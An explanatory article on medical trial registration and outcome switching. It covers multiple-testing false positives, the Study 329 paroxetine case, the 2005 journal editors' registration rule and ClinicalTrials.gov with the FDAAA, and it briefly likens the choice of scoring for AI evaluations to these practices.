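# Trial Registration, Outcome-Switching Audits and Pre-Committed AI Evaluations

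## What a sponsor can change after seeing the results

Trial registration means entering the main features of a medical trial in a public, dated register before the first participant enrols. Leading medical journals have required it of drug trials since 2005, to stop companies from quietly changing what they set out to measure after seeing the results. Researchers outside medicine call the same practice preregistration, and some people now propose it for tests of AI models. The case for it depends on how much freedom people have when they run an ordinary study.

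A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. The *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, the international standard for trials of medicines, published in Europe by the European Medicines Agency (2026), defines one as any study that intervenes in human participants to discover or verify a product's effects or to identify its adverse reactions. The usual design randomly assigns participants to the new drug or to a comparator, which may be a placebo, an existing medicine or standard care. The sponsor is the company, institution or person responsible for starting and managing the trial and arranging its funding, and for a new drug this is usually the manufacturer. The protocol is the full written plan, with the trial's objectives, design, methods and statistics. Sponsors may amend it during the trial, provided that they document the change.

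Most trials measure many things. A trial of a heart drug might count heart attacks, strokes, deaths and hospital admissions, and record blood pressure at half a dozen visits. The primary outcome is the one measurement, or the few, that the sponsor says in advance will decide whether the trial succeeded. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, 2023) quotes the definition in CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for randomised trials. CONSORT defines the primary outcome as the one of greatest importance to patients, clinicians, funders and policy makers, and says researchers usually base the number of participants on it. It advises against having several primary outcomes.

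The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, ranks trial outcomes in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Primary outcomes establish whether the drug works. Secondary outcomes can support further claims once the primary outcome has shown an effect. Exploratory outcomes are used for research and to generate new hypotheses, and they generally support no conclusions.

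### How chance produces a success

Even if a drug does nothing, the treated group and the comparison group will differ a little, because no two groups of patients are alike. To judge whether a difference is more than luck, statisticians compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the drug had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 5% or less. One in twenty tests of a useless drug will therefore give a significant result by chance, which is called a false positive.

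When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% threshold has a one in twenty chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of outcomes tested. With two independent outcomes it is about 10%, because the chance that neither gives a false positive is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. With six, in Bishop's worked example, it is 26.5%. With ten it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and with fourteen it is more than 50%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated the ten-outcome case with no real effect and also found a rate of roughly 40%. Larger samples did not lower the rate, because the threshold allows the same 5% error per test in a study of 30 people per group as in one of 300.

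The 40% figure counts errors in both directions. A conventional two-sided test splits its 5% error rate evenly, with 2.5% for a drug that falsely looks better than the comparator and 2.5% for one that falsely looks worse. Only the first kind of error can give a sponsor a false success. The FDA calculates the chance of at least one such error across ten tests as 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. That is a fairer figure than 40% for a sponsor with ten chances to succeed, but it is still about nine times the 2.5% that the regulator means to allow.

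Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but outcomes in real trials are typically correlated, according to *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*. Correlation lowers the risk of at least one false positive. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, they will probably have fewer heart attacks and also fewer hospital admissions, so the same luck produces both false positives. The second outcome therefore adds less risk, and it adds none if the two are perfectly correlated. Bishop converts this into an effective number of tests. Six outcomes with a correlation of 0.8 count as 2.8 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.4 they still count as 5.2, so moderate correlation offers little protection.

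### Choices that are each defensible

Picking among outcomes is only one way to get extra chances at a significant result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the wider problem "researcher degrees of freedom". These are choices that a researcher can defend on their merits but can also make after seeing how they affect the result, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare and which background variables to adjust for. Simmons and his colleagues looked through about 30 articles in one journal to see how psychologists dealt with implausibly quick answers in reaction-time studies. Some excluded the fastest 2.5%, while others excluded everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs was wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them, including the one that happened to give a significant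 result.

"False-Positive Psychology" used a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. It first reported that 20 students had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by their dates of birth (p = 0.040). Every number was true, but the full account later in the article disclosed that the researchers had tested 34 students in three groups and dropped one group. They had also collected a dozen measures and mentioned two, and had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. The effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

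In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, being able to choose between two correlated outcomes, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Tested separately, being able to add ten people per group after a disappointing first result raised it to 7.7%, an optional adjustment for gender to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three groups to 12.6%. With all four options combined, the rate was 61%. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the right choice and the researcher's desire for a particular answer, rather than to fraud.

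Drug trial sponsors have similar freedom, because they can change how an outcome is defined while keeping its name. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one randomised trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Depending on the definition, the same patients showed a large benefit or no clear benefit. The reanalysis showed that somebody could have picked a definition to suit the result, but not that anyone had. A developer that decides how to score an AI model's attempts at a task has a comparable choice.

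### Hiding, switching, stopping and rewriting

People often run together four practices that leave different traces in the record.

A sponsor can hide a whole study by not publishing it. A sponsor that runs ten trials of a useless drug, each with one outcome, has the same chance of at least one false positive as it would in a single trial with ten independent outcomes. If it publishes only the trial that succeeded, the article may be faultless, and checking it will not expose the problem. Simmons and colleagues conceded that their remedy, fuller disclosure within each article, could not address this. Only a list of the trials that sponsors have begun can show which results were never reported.

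Outcome switching happens in published studies, when the article reports outcomes that differ from those in the plan without telling the reader, as in Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in adolescents. A sponsor can demote a failed primary outcome to secondary, leave it out, promote a secondary outcome that did well, add a new one or report the original one at a different date. Prieto and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of studies have some discrepancy in a primary outcome. A discrepancy does not prove bias, because investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome midway, and a change that they declare and explain is legitimate. Judging a change requires knowing when they made it and whether they already knew the results.

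A sponsor can keep the same outcome but stop collecting data when the result looks good. In a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher began with ten people per group, tested for significance after adding each further pair, and stopped at the first significant result or at fifty per group. With no real effect, the researcher still got a significant result 22% of the time. Starting with twenty per group lowered the rate only to 16%. The p-value fluctuates as data accumulate, so someone free to stop at any time can stop when it is low, even if the next few participants would have raised it. Checking results early can be legitimate, and in a long trial it can protect patients. Sponsors may appoint an independent committee to review the data at intervals and recommend whether to continue. Statisticians also have methods that set a stricter threshold for each look, but these depend on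 a plan for the looks.

The last practice is to present an after-the-fact hypothesis as planned. Psychologists call it HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish it from searching for a significant p-value, in which a researcher keeps the hypothesis and tries different analyses to make the data fit it. A researcher who HARKs keeps the data and changes the hypothesis. The two overlap in practice, because switching to a very different outcome also changes the hypothesis.

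HARKing matters because it hides the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher tests a claim with a method fixed in advance. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher looks for patterns and chooses the method after seeing the data. A p-value has its ordinary meaning only in a confirmatory analysis. In an exploratory one, it comes from the best of many tries, and the reader seldom knows how many. Reito, Christensen and Overgaard (2026), in *HARKing, transparency, and honesty in reporting*, treat the distinction as a continuum, with a registered study of a single question near one end and an unregistered search through old records at the other. They write about orthopaedics, where national registers of joint replacements hold thousands of variables and a search will nearly always find something. They do not object to searching, and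 an author who says openly that a hypothesis came from the data has done nothing wrong. Simmons and colleagues add that the next step is to repeat the same design and analysis with new participants.

### What makes a plan binding

In 2011 Simmons and colleagues asked mainly for disclosure. They wanted authors to list every measure, report every group and set the rule for ending data collection in advance. They were sympathetic to a public repository of all studies but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn placed the most weight on preregistering analyses. The shift makes sense because readers must take on trust a disclosure made after the results are in, but they can check a paper against a plan filed beforehand.

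A plan can limit what a sponsor changes after seeing the results only if it has four properties, and the first is exactness. A protocol that gives the outcome only as "pain" leaves open which questionnaire will be used, in which week, and whether the result will be an average change or the share of patients who improve by some margin. According to Prieto and colleagues, a full definition must specify the variable, the time point, the metric, the way of combining patients' scores and the method of assessment. If any of these is missing, the sponsor can choose it later without formally departing from the plan, as the eight definitions of bleeding show.

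The plan also needs a date that outsiders can verify, so it has to be in a public register that keeps old versions. The date has to fall before the sponsor could know the results. In many trials, participants and staff do not know who is receiving which treatment, and the FDA advises sponsors not to change the analysis plan once they have lifted that masking and run the analyses. Amendments need dates too, because changing the primary outcome a week after unmasking is more suspect than changing it in the second month of enrolment.

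Then someone has to compare the plan with the report, which is dull work that isn't clearly anyone's job. Prieto and colleagues think peer reviewers and journal editors should do it, looking up the register entry themselves instead of assuming that the report matches the plan. Leaving it to readers is unlikely to work. Simmons and colleagues rejected merely posting data and materials for a similar reason, that it asks too much of people who only want to know whether to believe a claim.

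Finally, a mismatch must carry a penalty for the sponsor. Simmons and colleagues reasoned that an author who leaves out an inconvenient measure faces no penalty when journals don't require a complete list. If a journal does require one, the same author has to write a false statement, which can end a career. The argument holds only where editors enforce the rule. A drug regulator has more leverage because sponsors want rigorous-sounding conclusions on a drug's label, and the FDA advises that the label should not imply such a conclusion from an analysis outside the prespecified testing strategy.

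Even a plan with all four properties does not stop a sponsor from choosing a comparator, dose or test because it favors the product, registering it, and reporting the results exactly as planned. Registration makes that choice public, so a critic may notice it, but as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot remove a bias that was in the design from the start.

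## Study 329 and the journal editors' rule of 2005

Study 329 tested whether the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, helped adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored the trial in the 1990s, and the investigators published it in 2001 as a success. Readers could not compare the article with the protocol until lawsuits made the company's documents public. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, used those documents to argue that the article had reported the results selectively. The protocol and the patient data are now available, so readers can go through the planned outcomes one at a time.

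### What the protocol specified and what the trial found

Between April 1994 and March 1997, twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18. The investigators randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo for eight weeks. Patients could then stay on the same treatment for six more months.

The main instrument was the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression that runs from 0 to 52, with higher scores for worse symptoms. Patients' scores averaged about 19 at the start. In the protocol, SmithKline Beecham named two primary outcomes, the change in Hamilton score over the eight weeks and the share of patients who responded to treatment, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The company planned the trial to detect a 4-point difference between drug and placebo,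 which it considered large enough to matter to patients.

Five of the secondary outcomes were changes in the depression items of a psychiatric interview (the K-SADS-L), the clinician's overall impression, and scores on questionnaires about independence, self-esteem and general health. The others were the number of patients who relapsed during the extra six months and the characteristics that predicted who would respond.

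In 2013 a group of researchers who republish misreported trials asked GlaxoSmithKline whether it meant to correct the record on Study 329. The company gave no sign that it would, so the group published its own reanalysis in the BMJ, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015). The reanalysis followed the original protocol, which required using the last available score for patients who dropped out. The table gives the results. Each p-value comes from a test of all three groups together.

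| Outcome in the protocol | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Primary: patients who responded | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | 55 of 94 (58.5%) | 48 of 87 (55.2%) | 0.27 |
| Fall in K-SADS-L depression score | 11.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Clinician's overall impression (lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
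| Rise in independence score | 14.7 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 0.39 |
| Rise in self-esteem score | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.88 |
| Fall in sickness impact score | 11.4 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 0.23 |
| Relapses among patients who continued | 25 of 51 (49%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 12 of 34 (35%) | 0.44 |

None of the p-values is close to 0.05. Patients on paroxetine did slightly better than patients on placebo on every eight-week measure, but their advantage on the Hamilton scale was 1.6 points, less than half the difference the company had planned to detect. They relapsed more often, but the relapse figures are imprecise because more than 60% of patients in each group dropped out during the extra six months. Le Noury and colleagues dropped the outcome on predictors of response because the three groups did not differ significantly, so there was no response to predict.

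### The outcomes in the 2001 article

Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". They named the protocol's two primary outcomes correctly in their methods section, and added five depression measures that they described as "declared a priori", that is, in advance. Of these seven measures, they reported that paroxetine beat placebo significantly on four:

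- a final Hamilton score of 8 or below
- the single question about depressed mood on the Hamilton scale
- the depressed mood item of the psychiatric interview
- the share of patients whom clinicians rated "much" or "very much" improved

Le Noury and colleagues found none of the four in any version of the protocol.

The Hamilton measure is the most instructive because Keller and colleagues presented it in their results as the primary outcome. The protocol counted patients as responders if their score fell to 8 or below or fell by at least half. Keller and colleagues reported only those who reached 8 or below, 57 of 90 on paroxetine (63.3%) and 40 of 87 on placebo (46%), with a p-value of 0.02. Including the patients whose scores halved without reaching 8 adds three responders on paroxetine and eight on placebo. The gap then shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 11, and a simple comparison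 gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

A careful reader could have noticed this from the article alone, since its methods section gives the full definition, but some readers missed it. A 2006 review, among the later citations collected by the campaign group Healthy Skepticism, gave the trial's p-value on the full definition as 0.02. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* (Berard, 2006) more accurately described the evidence from Study 329 as suggestive and "based on secondary endpoints". It reported a second trial, in which 286 patients received paroxetine or placebo for twelve weeks. The share who responded was similar in both groups (p = 0.702).

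The sponsor also had many chances to find a favourable result. In its internal report, it compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 variables, in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. If neither drug had any effect, five or six of those would still be statistically significant on average, in one direction or the other. Keller and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. They also skipped a safeguard in the protocol, which allowed a comparison of one drug with placebo only if a test of all three groups had first found a difference.

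Nobody outside the company has seen the document that would show whether the extra measures were chosen in advance. According to the sponsor's internal report, they were in an analysis plan it drew up about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. If that is true, the company chose them without knowing the results, which is a point in its favour. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GlaxoSmithKline for the plan and did not get it. The protocol required the company to file any change as an amendment. It had filed amendments on other matters, but none that mentioned these measures.

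### Harms and the limits of the reanalysis

The protocol did not specify a system for classifying side effects, and the choice made a large difference. SmithKline Beecham used its own system, which put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability". By Le Noury and colleagues' count, Keller and colleagues reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in five patients on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo. The reanalysis, which used the system now standard among regulators and included the period when patients were coming off the drugs, found eleven, four and two, counting one possible case on imipramine and one on placebo.

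These counts depend on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues classified events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, but they acknowledged that other reasonable decisions would give different figures. They read the original case records of only 93 of the 275 patients, choosing those who had withdrawn and others already known to have become suicidal. Two of the researchers had also worked against the company, as they declared in the BMJ. One had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid the other to analyse company documents for a class action.

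None of this weakens the findings on efficacy. The reanalysis produced the same figures as the sponsor's internal report, so the dispute is about which outcomes and tests should have counted. GlaxoSmithKline told the researchers that the 2001 article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not false or misleading. The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015) reported that Keller also stood by his conclusions.

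The article is still in print. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped to publish a misleading article. The journal attached its first warning, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025. Other publications had cited the article 451 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). On 24 March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction, because the lawyer who brought it lacked standing. The journal's review was still open when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared. The lawyer has since sued again, this time for a corrective notice that buyers would see before paying for the article, according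 to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

### The New York lawsuit

Study 329 was the first published of several trials of paroxetine in young people. In June 2004 the attorney general of New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud. His complaint, as summarised in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, alleged that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data, giving the false impression that Paxil was safe and effective for depressed children. The company settled for $2.5 million and promised to make its trial data accessible. Because GlaxoSmithKline had to post its results online, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) could later analyse all of its paroxetine trials, published and unpublished, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

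Medical journal editors announced their registration rule three months after the suit. They did not mention the suit, GlaxoSmithKline or paroxetine in the announcement or in their follow-up statements of 2005 and 2007, so any influence has to be inferred. They did describe a problem close to the one New York had alleged, writing that results that threaten financial interests are especially likely to stay unpublished. But the idea of a public register was much older, and in 2007 the editors cited a call for one from 1986. A register would also cover every sponsor, not just the one company bound by the settlement. At most, the record supports the claim that the suit made an old proposal more urgent.

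### What the editors required

The rule came from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose members included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. In September 2004 the committee published *Clinical Trial Registration* in all eleven member journals at once. The editors would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public register by the time the first patient enrolled.

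The editors required any trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 to be registered by the time enrolment started. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Registering these older trials would show that they existed, but it could not prove that the sponsors had chosen their outcomes before seeing any data.

The editors defined a clinical trial as a study that assigns people in advance to an intervention or comparison group to find out whether a medical intervention affects a health outcome. They exempted small, early phase 1 studies that look for serious toxicity or measure how the body processes a drug. They accepted any register that was free to the public, searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit body with some means of checking entries. At the time, the only one they knew of was ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National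 Library of Medicine runs.

In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues clarified in *Update on Trials Registration* which trials the rule covered. It applied only to trials with a comparison group, and registration was compulsory for phase 3 trials, the large ones meant to change medical practice. Some trials fell in between because they studied the biology of a disease or prepared for larger trials, and each editor would decide case by case whether to accept these unregistered.

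The update also adopted the World Health Organization (WHO) minimum data set of 20 items. Most give identifying details: the trial's number and registration date, funders, sponsors, contacts, titles and ethics approval. Others describe its design, including the condition, the treatment, who can take part, the start date and the target number of participants. The last two are the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes, each with the time of measurement, as in "blood pressure at 12 months". The editors said they would treat an entry as inadequate if any field was missing or uninformative.

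Naming an outcome and when it will be measured still doesn't define it as fully as Prieto and colleagues call for. SmithKline Beecham could have satisfied the 2005 rule by registering "response on the Hamilton scale at eight weeks". That entry would have matched both versions of the response measure, the one with a p-value of about 0.12 and the one with 0.02.

### Why refusing publication worked

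The editors had no legal authority over drug companies and could only refuse their manuscripts. This was a strong sanction because published articles are valuable to companies, as Study 329 shows. Brown University's 2001 press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds*, quoted Keller calling the trial the "first substantial evidence" of a safe and effective antidepressant for adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote the journal article on the trial, which the article's authors have denied. It also says that SmithKline Beecham sent copies to doctors who were already prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use regulators had not approved.

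The timing of the requirement mattered more than the threat. A company has to register a trial before the first patient enrols, when it does not yet know whether the results will be worth publishing, and it cannot fix the omission afterwards. If it might want to publish any of its trials in these journals, the safe course is to register all of them, including those that will fail. Registering takes little effort, and failing to register could keep a trial out of the *New England Journal*. Since the member journals all adopted the rule together, a company turned away by one could not go to another member instead.

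The sanction has no effect on a sponsor that never intended to publish. The rule also did not bind other journals, since the editors wrote that they spoke "only for ourselves", although they encouraged others to follow. The journal that published Study 329 was not a member of the editors' group. It had accepted the article after *JAMA* turned it down, so even a strict rule at *JAMA* would not have stopped the sponsor from submitting it elsewhere.

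Registering a trial also did not oblige the sponsor to report the registered outcomes. In 2005 the editors promised to review the register entries when deciding whether to consider a trial, but they did not promise in any of their three statements to compare a manuscript's outcomes with the registered ones.

### Secrecy, burden and the editors' replies

The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would cause bureaucratic delay and reveal their research plans to competitors. The editors did not dispute either drawback, but argued that greater public confidence in research would make up for them, and that patients who volunteer for a trial deserve to know that its results will inform medical care.

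In practice the editors made some concessions to secrecy. Journals could accept unregistered trials case by case, and the editors said that compulsory registration of exploratory research might slow innovation. Companies could also enter a serial number in the data set in place of the name of a drug that was not yet on sale. A search of ClinicalTrials.gov on 4 May 2005 found company entries that revealed even less, giving the drug's name only as "investigational drug", although US law required the name of the treatment. The editors told sponsors to stop using meaningless phrases.

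By 2007 the editors felt able to withdraw the larger concession. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical trial registration*, recalled that the policy had caused "much angst" among researchers and sponsors, who feared it would be a burden and stifle competition. They still judged the response overwhelming, and wrote that registration, once the exception, was now the rule. The growth of ClinicalTrials.gov supports them. Deborah Zarin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health counted 13,153 registered trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%. That is roughly 460 new trials a week, more than double the rate of just over 200 a week that Laine and colleagues reported for April 2007, when the register held more than 40,000 trials. Much of the 2005 surge was probably sponsors registering older trials before the September deadline.

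Zarin and colleagues also looked at the fields for the treatment's name and the primary outcome. HealthDay's *Policy Boosts Clinical Trial Registration in 2005* (2005) reported that the entries were more complete in October than in May, but that Zarin and colleagues still saw "room for substantial improvement". "Complete" here meant only that the field had an entry.

### The rule since 2008 and how journals applied it

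The 2007 revision widened the rule. For trials that began enrolling on or after 1 July 2008, the editors adopted the WHO's definition of a trial: any study that assigns people in advance to a health-related intervention to evaluate its effects on health outcomes. A trial no longer needs a comparison group to be covered, and phase 1 trials are no longer exempt. Observational studies, in which the investigators do not decide who gets the treatment, remain outside the rule. Sponsors can use any of the five registers that the editors had already approved or any primary register in the WHO's network. The editors do not accept registration only in one of the network's partner registers, because for-profit companies run some of those. They also removed a possible reason for sponsors to hold back results by deciding that a summary of under 500 words in the trial's own register does not count as prior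 publication.

Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, examined whether the member journals followed their own rule. They studied 152 randomised trials that these journals published between September 2005 and April 2008, all registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. In 118 of them, recruitment began before registration. The September 2005 deadline allowed this for older trials, so for most of these early articles the register could not show that the trial's plan was set before patients were recruited.

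Many of the entries were also incomplete. When the sponsors first registered, the primary-outcome field was empty for 59 of the 152 trials (39%), although 48 of those 59 gave the primary outcome elsewhere in the entry, usually in the general description. The field for key secondary outcomes was empty for 67 trials (44%). The editors had promised in 2005 to treat entries with missing fields as inadequate, but they published these trials anyway. Trials registered before recruitment began, as the rule was designed to encourage, were more likely to have gaps. At least one of the nine items that Huić and colleagues checked was missing for 77% of them, compared with 48% of the others.

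Sponsors also changed the primary-outcome field in 21 trials between the first entry and publication, and in 20 of those they added an outcome. Some of these additions may only have filled in a blank, and Huić and colleagues did not establish whether the sponsors had seen any results by then. The published article differed from the register on the primary outcome in 59 trials, on key secondary outcomes in 98 and on the target number of participants in 118. Huić and colleagues counted an outcome missing from the proper field as a difference, so the 59 trials include incomplete entries as well as real changes, and the figure does not measure how often sponsors switched outcomes. They recommended that journals set up quality checks to catch such problems.

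## ClinicalTrials.gov and the law behind it

ClinicalTrials.gov is the largest register of clinical trials, and US law now requires many sponsors to use it whether or not they plan to publish. The National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs the site, but sponsors write the entries.

### What a sponsor enters and what staff check

The sponsor, or a lead investigator it designates, fills in the record online. US law calls whoever does this the "responsible party". Under the register's rulebook, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, the responsible party must make sure the information complies with the law. UW Clinical Trials' *ClinicalTrials.gov FAQs* describes the record as a summary of the most recently approved protocol, covering the design, the condition, the treatment, the outcomes and who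 can take part.

Each outcome has a title, a description of the measurement and a time frame. A newsletter for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a model entry for "median overall survival". The description defines survival as the time from the first treatment to death or the end of the study, and explains how to count patients who lose touch with the investigators. The time frame is "up to 5 years". Another model entry, for the level of a drug in the blood, lists 17 sampling times, from just before the first dose to 72 hours after it.

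For example, in February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases registered a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in adults hospitalized with Covid-19, under the number NCT04280705. The first version of the record gave the primary outcome as the patient's condition on a scale from death to discharge, and the time frame as day 15.

ClinicalTrials.gov staff review each new record before issuing its registration number. According to UW Clinical Trials, this has usually taken 2 to 14 days, or longer if the reviewers had questions. Reviewers look for missing fields, contradictions and outcomes that cannot be measured. Sponsors do not have to submit the protocol when they register, so reviewers cannot check that the registered outcome matches it. They also do not judge whether the outcome matters to patients or whether the comparison is fair.

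### How a vague entry leaves the choice open

Investigators often enter the purpose of the trial in the register where a measurement belongs. CU Anschutz's *Outcome Measures versus Protocol Outcomes*, a guide for researchers at the University of Colorado's medical campus, warns against entries such as "MRI results" and "to determine the safety and efficacy of Drug Y". An MRI scan yields many numbers, and an entry that names none of them lets the sponsor choose among them later. CU Anschutz's *Outcome Measure Checklist* (2020) calls for one variable per outcome. If the outcome is a score, the entry should give the scale's full name, its range and whether a higher number is better or worse.

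Suppose the sponsor of an antidepressant registers "improvement in symptoms" at eight weeks. In Study 329, that entry would have covered both the primary outcomes that failed and the measures the 2001 article reported as successes. A more exact entry reduces the sponsor's choice of what to report but doesn't eliminate it.

| Registered primary outcome | What the sponsor can still choose after seeing the data |
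|---|---|
| "Improvement in symptoms", 8 weeks | The scale, who does the rating, whether to compare averages or the share of patients who improved, and how much improvement counts |
| "Change in Hamilton depression score", 8 weeks | Whether to compare averages or the share who improved by some margin, and how to treat patients who dropped out |
| "Average change in total Hamilton depression score (0 to 52, higher is worse) from the start of treatment to week 8" | How to treat patients who dropped out, and which characteristics to adjust for |

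Even the last entry leaves the analysis open, because the register does not require an analysis plan at registration. Since 2017 federal rules have required sponsors to upload the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan, but only when they submit results. The public therefore sees the plan after the sponsor has seen the data, and has to rely on the date the sponsor put on it. This is still better than what happened with Study 329, whose analysis plan GlaxoSmithKline never handed over.

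### Recovering the original outcomes

A sponsor can edit its record at any time, and should do so when the trial changes. The register keeps each earlier version with its date, and anyone can compare two versions side by side in the "Record History" tab. To find the original outcomes, a reader opens the first version and checks that it is dated before the first patient enrolled. If the primary outcome later changed, the reader compares the date of that version with the date when the last patients reached the outcome.

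In mid-April 2020, the investigators changed the primary outcome in the remdesivir record from the patient's condition on day 15 to the time to recovery, measured over 29 days. About two weeks later, the institute announced that remdesivir shortened recovery. A reader who knew only those two dates would have had good reason to be suspicious.

The investigators explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that evidence from outside the trial had shown the illness lasted longer than they had assumed, so a single check on day 15 might miss a real benefit. The statisticians had proposed the change on 22 March, without knowing which patients had received the drug. The investigators still reported the original outcome as a secondary one, and it also favoured remdesivir.

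So the history alone can prove that an outcome changed and give the latest date by which the sponsor had decided to change it. To learn how much earlier the decision came and what the people who made it knew, a reader needs the protocol's amendments and the records of who had access to the data.

### From a patients' directory to a worldwide habit

Congress created the register to help patients find trials to join, not to prevent outcome switching. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 told the NIH to set up a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000. The Act asked for the purpose of the drug, who could take part, where the trial was running and whom to contact, but it did not ask for outcomes.

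Registration was still rare when the journal editors made it a condition of publication from 2005. Viergever and Li (2015), in *Trends in global clinical trial registration*, counted the trials in the World Health Organization's database, which combines records from 16 registers. Sponsors registered 3,294 trials in 2004, 15,752 in 2005 and 23,384 in 2013. Nobody knows how many trials take place each year, so Viergever and Li compared these counts with the number of published articles about trials. There were 12 newly registered trials for every 100 such articles in 2004 and 53 in 2005.

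Enrolment dates confirm that part of the 2005 jump came from the late registration of older trials. Registration rose more slowly in some countries, including India and Japan, where it climbed only after local measures encouraged and enforced it. This suggests that the editors' condition had less effect there on its own.

The annual totals also include trials that sponsors registered late. Of the trials registered in 2013, 24.9% had enrolled their first patient in 2012 or earlier. The true share of late entries must be higher, because the 24.9% excludes trials that, for example, began in January 2013 and were registered that June. For a late entry, the first version of the record is no proof that the sponsor fixed its outcomes before the trial began. Registration has kept growing since 2013. Viergever and Li found 186,523 trials in all registers up to the end of that year, and by the end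 of 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov alone held more than 500,000 studies, though that total includes observational research.

### The 2007 Act and the 2017 rule

In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), which requires sponsors to register many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and post their results there. The law covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices if the trial has some link to the United States, such as a study site there. It exempts phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors must register within 21 days after the first patient enrols, slightly later than the editors allow.

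Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when investigators collect the last measurement for the primary outcome. The sponsor must enter them in tables covering each registered primary and secondary outcome and the adverse events. A rule that took effect in January 2017 spelled out these duties and extended results reporting to products the FDA has not approved. A sponsor still seeking approval can delay reporting for up to two years by filing a certificate.

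Unlike the editors' rule, the Act binds a company that has abandoned a failed drug and has no use for a journal article. According to National Law Review, the legal obligation applies whether or not the product reaches the market and whether the results are good or bad. The Act also covers results, which the editors never required anyone to publish.

But the Act covers fewer trials than the editors' policy does. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a reprint from the magazine *Undark*, cites a 2021 estimate that the Act covers a little less than a quarter of all trials. A trial of psychotherapy is usually outside the Act, but its investigators need to register it if they want to publish in a member journal. Editors can also enforce their policy easily, by checking the registration date and rejecting the manuscript, whereas the FDA has to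 find the missing trial, establish that the Act covers it and pursue the sponsor.

### Penalties on paper and in practice

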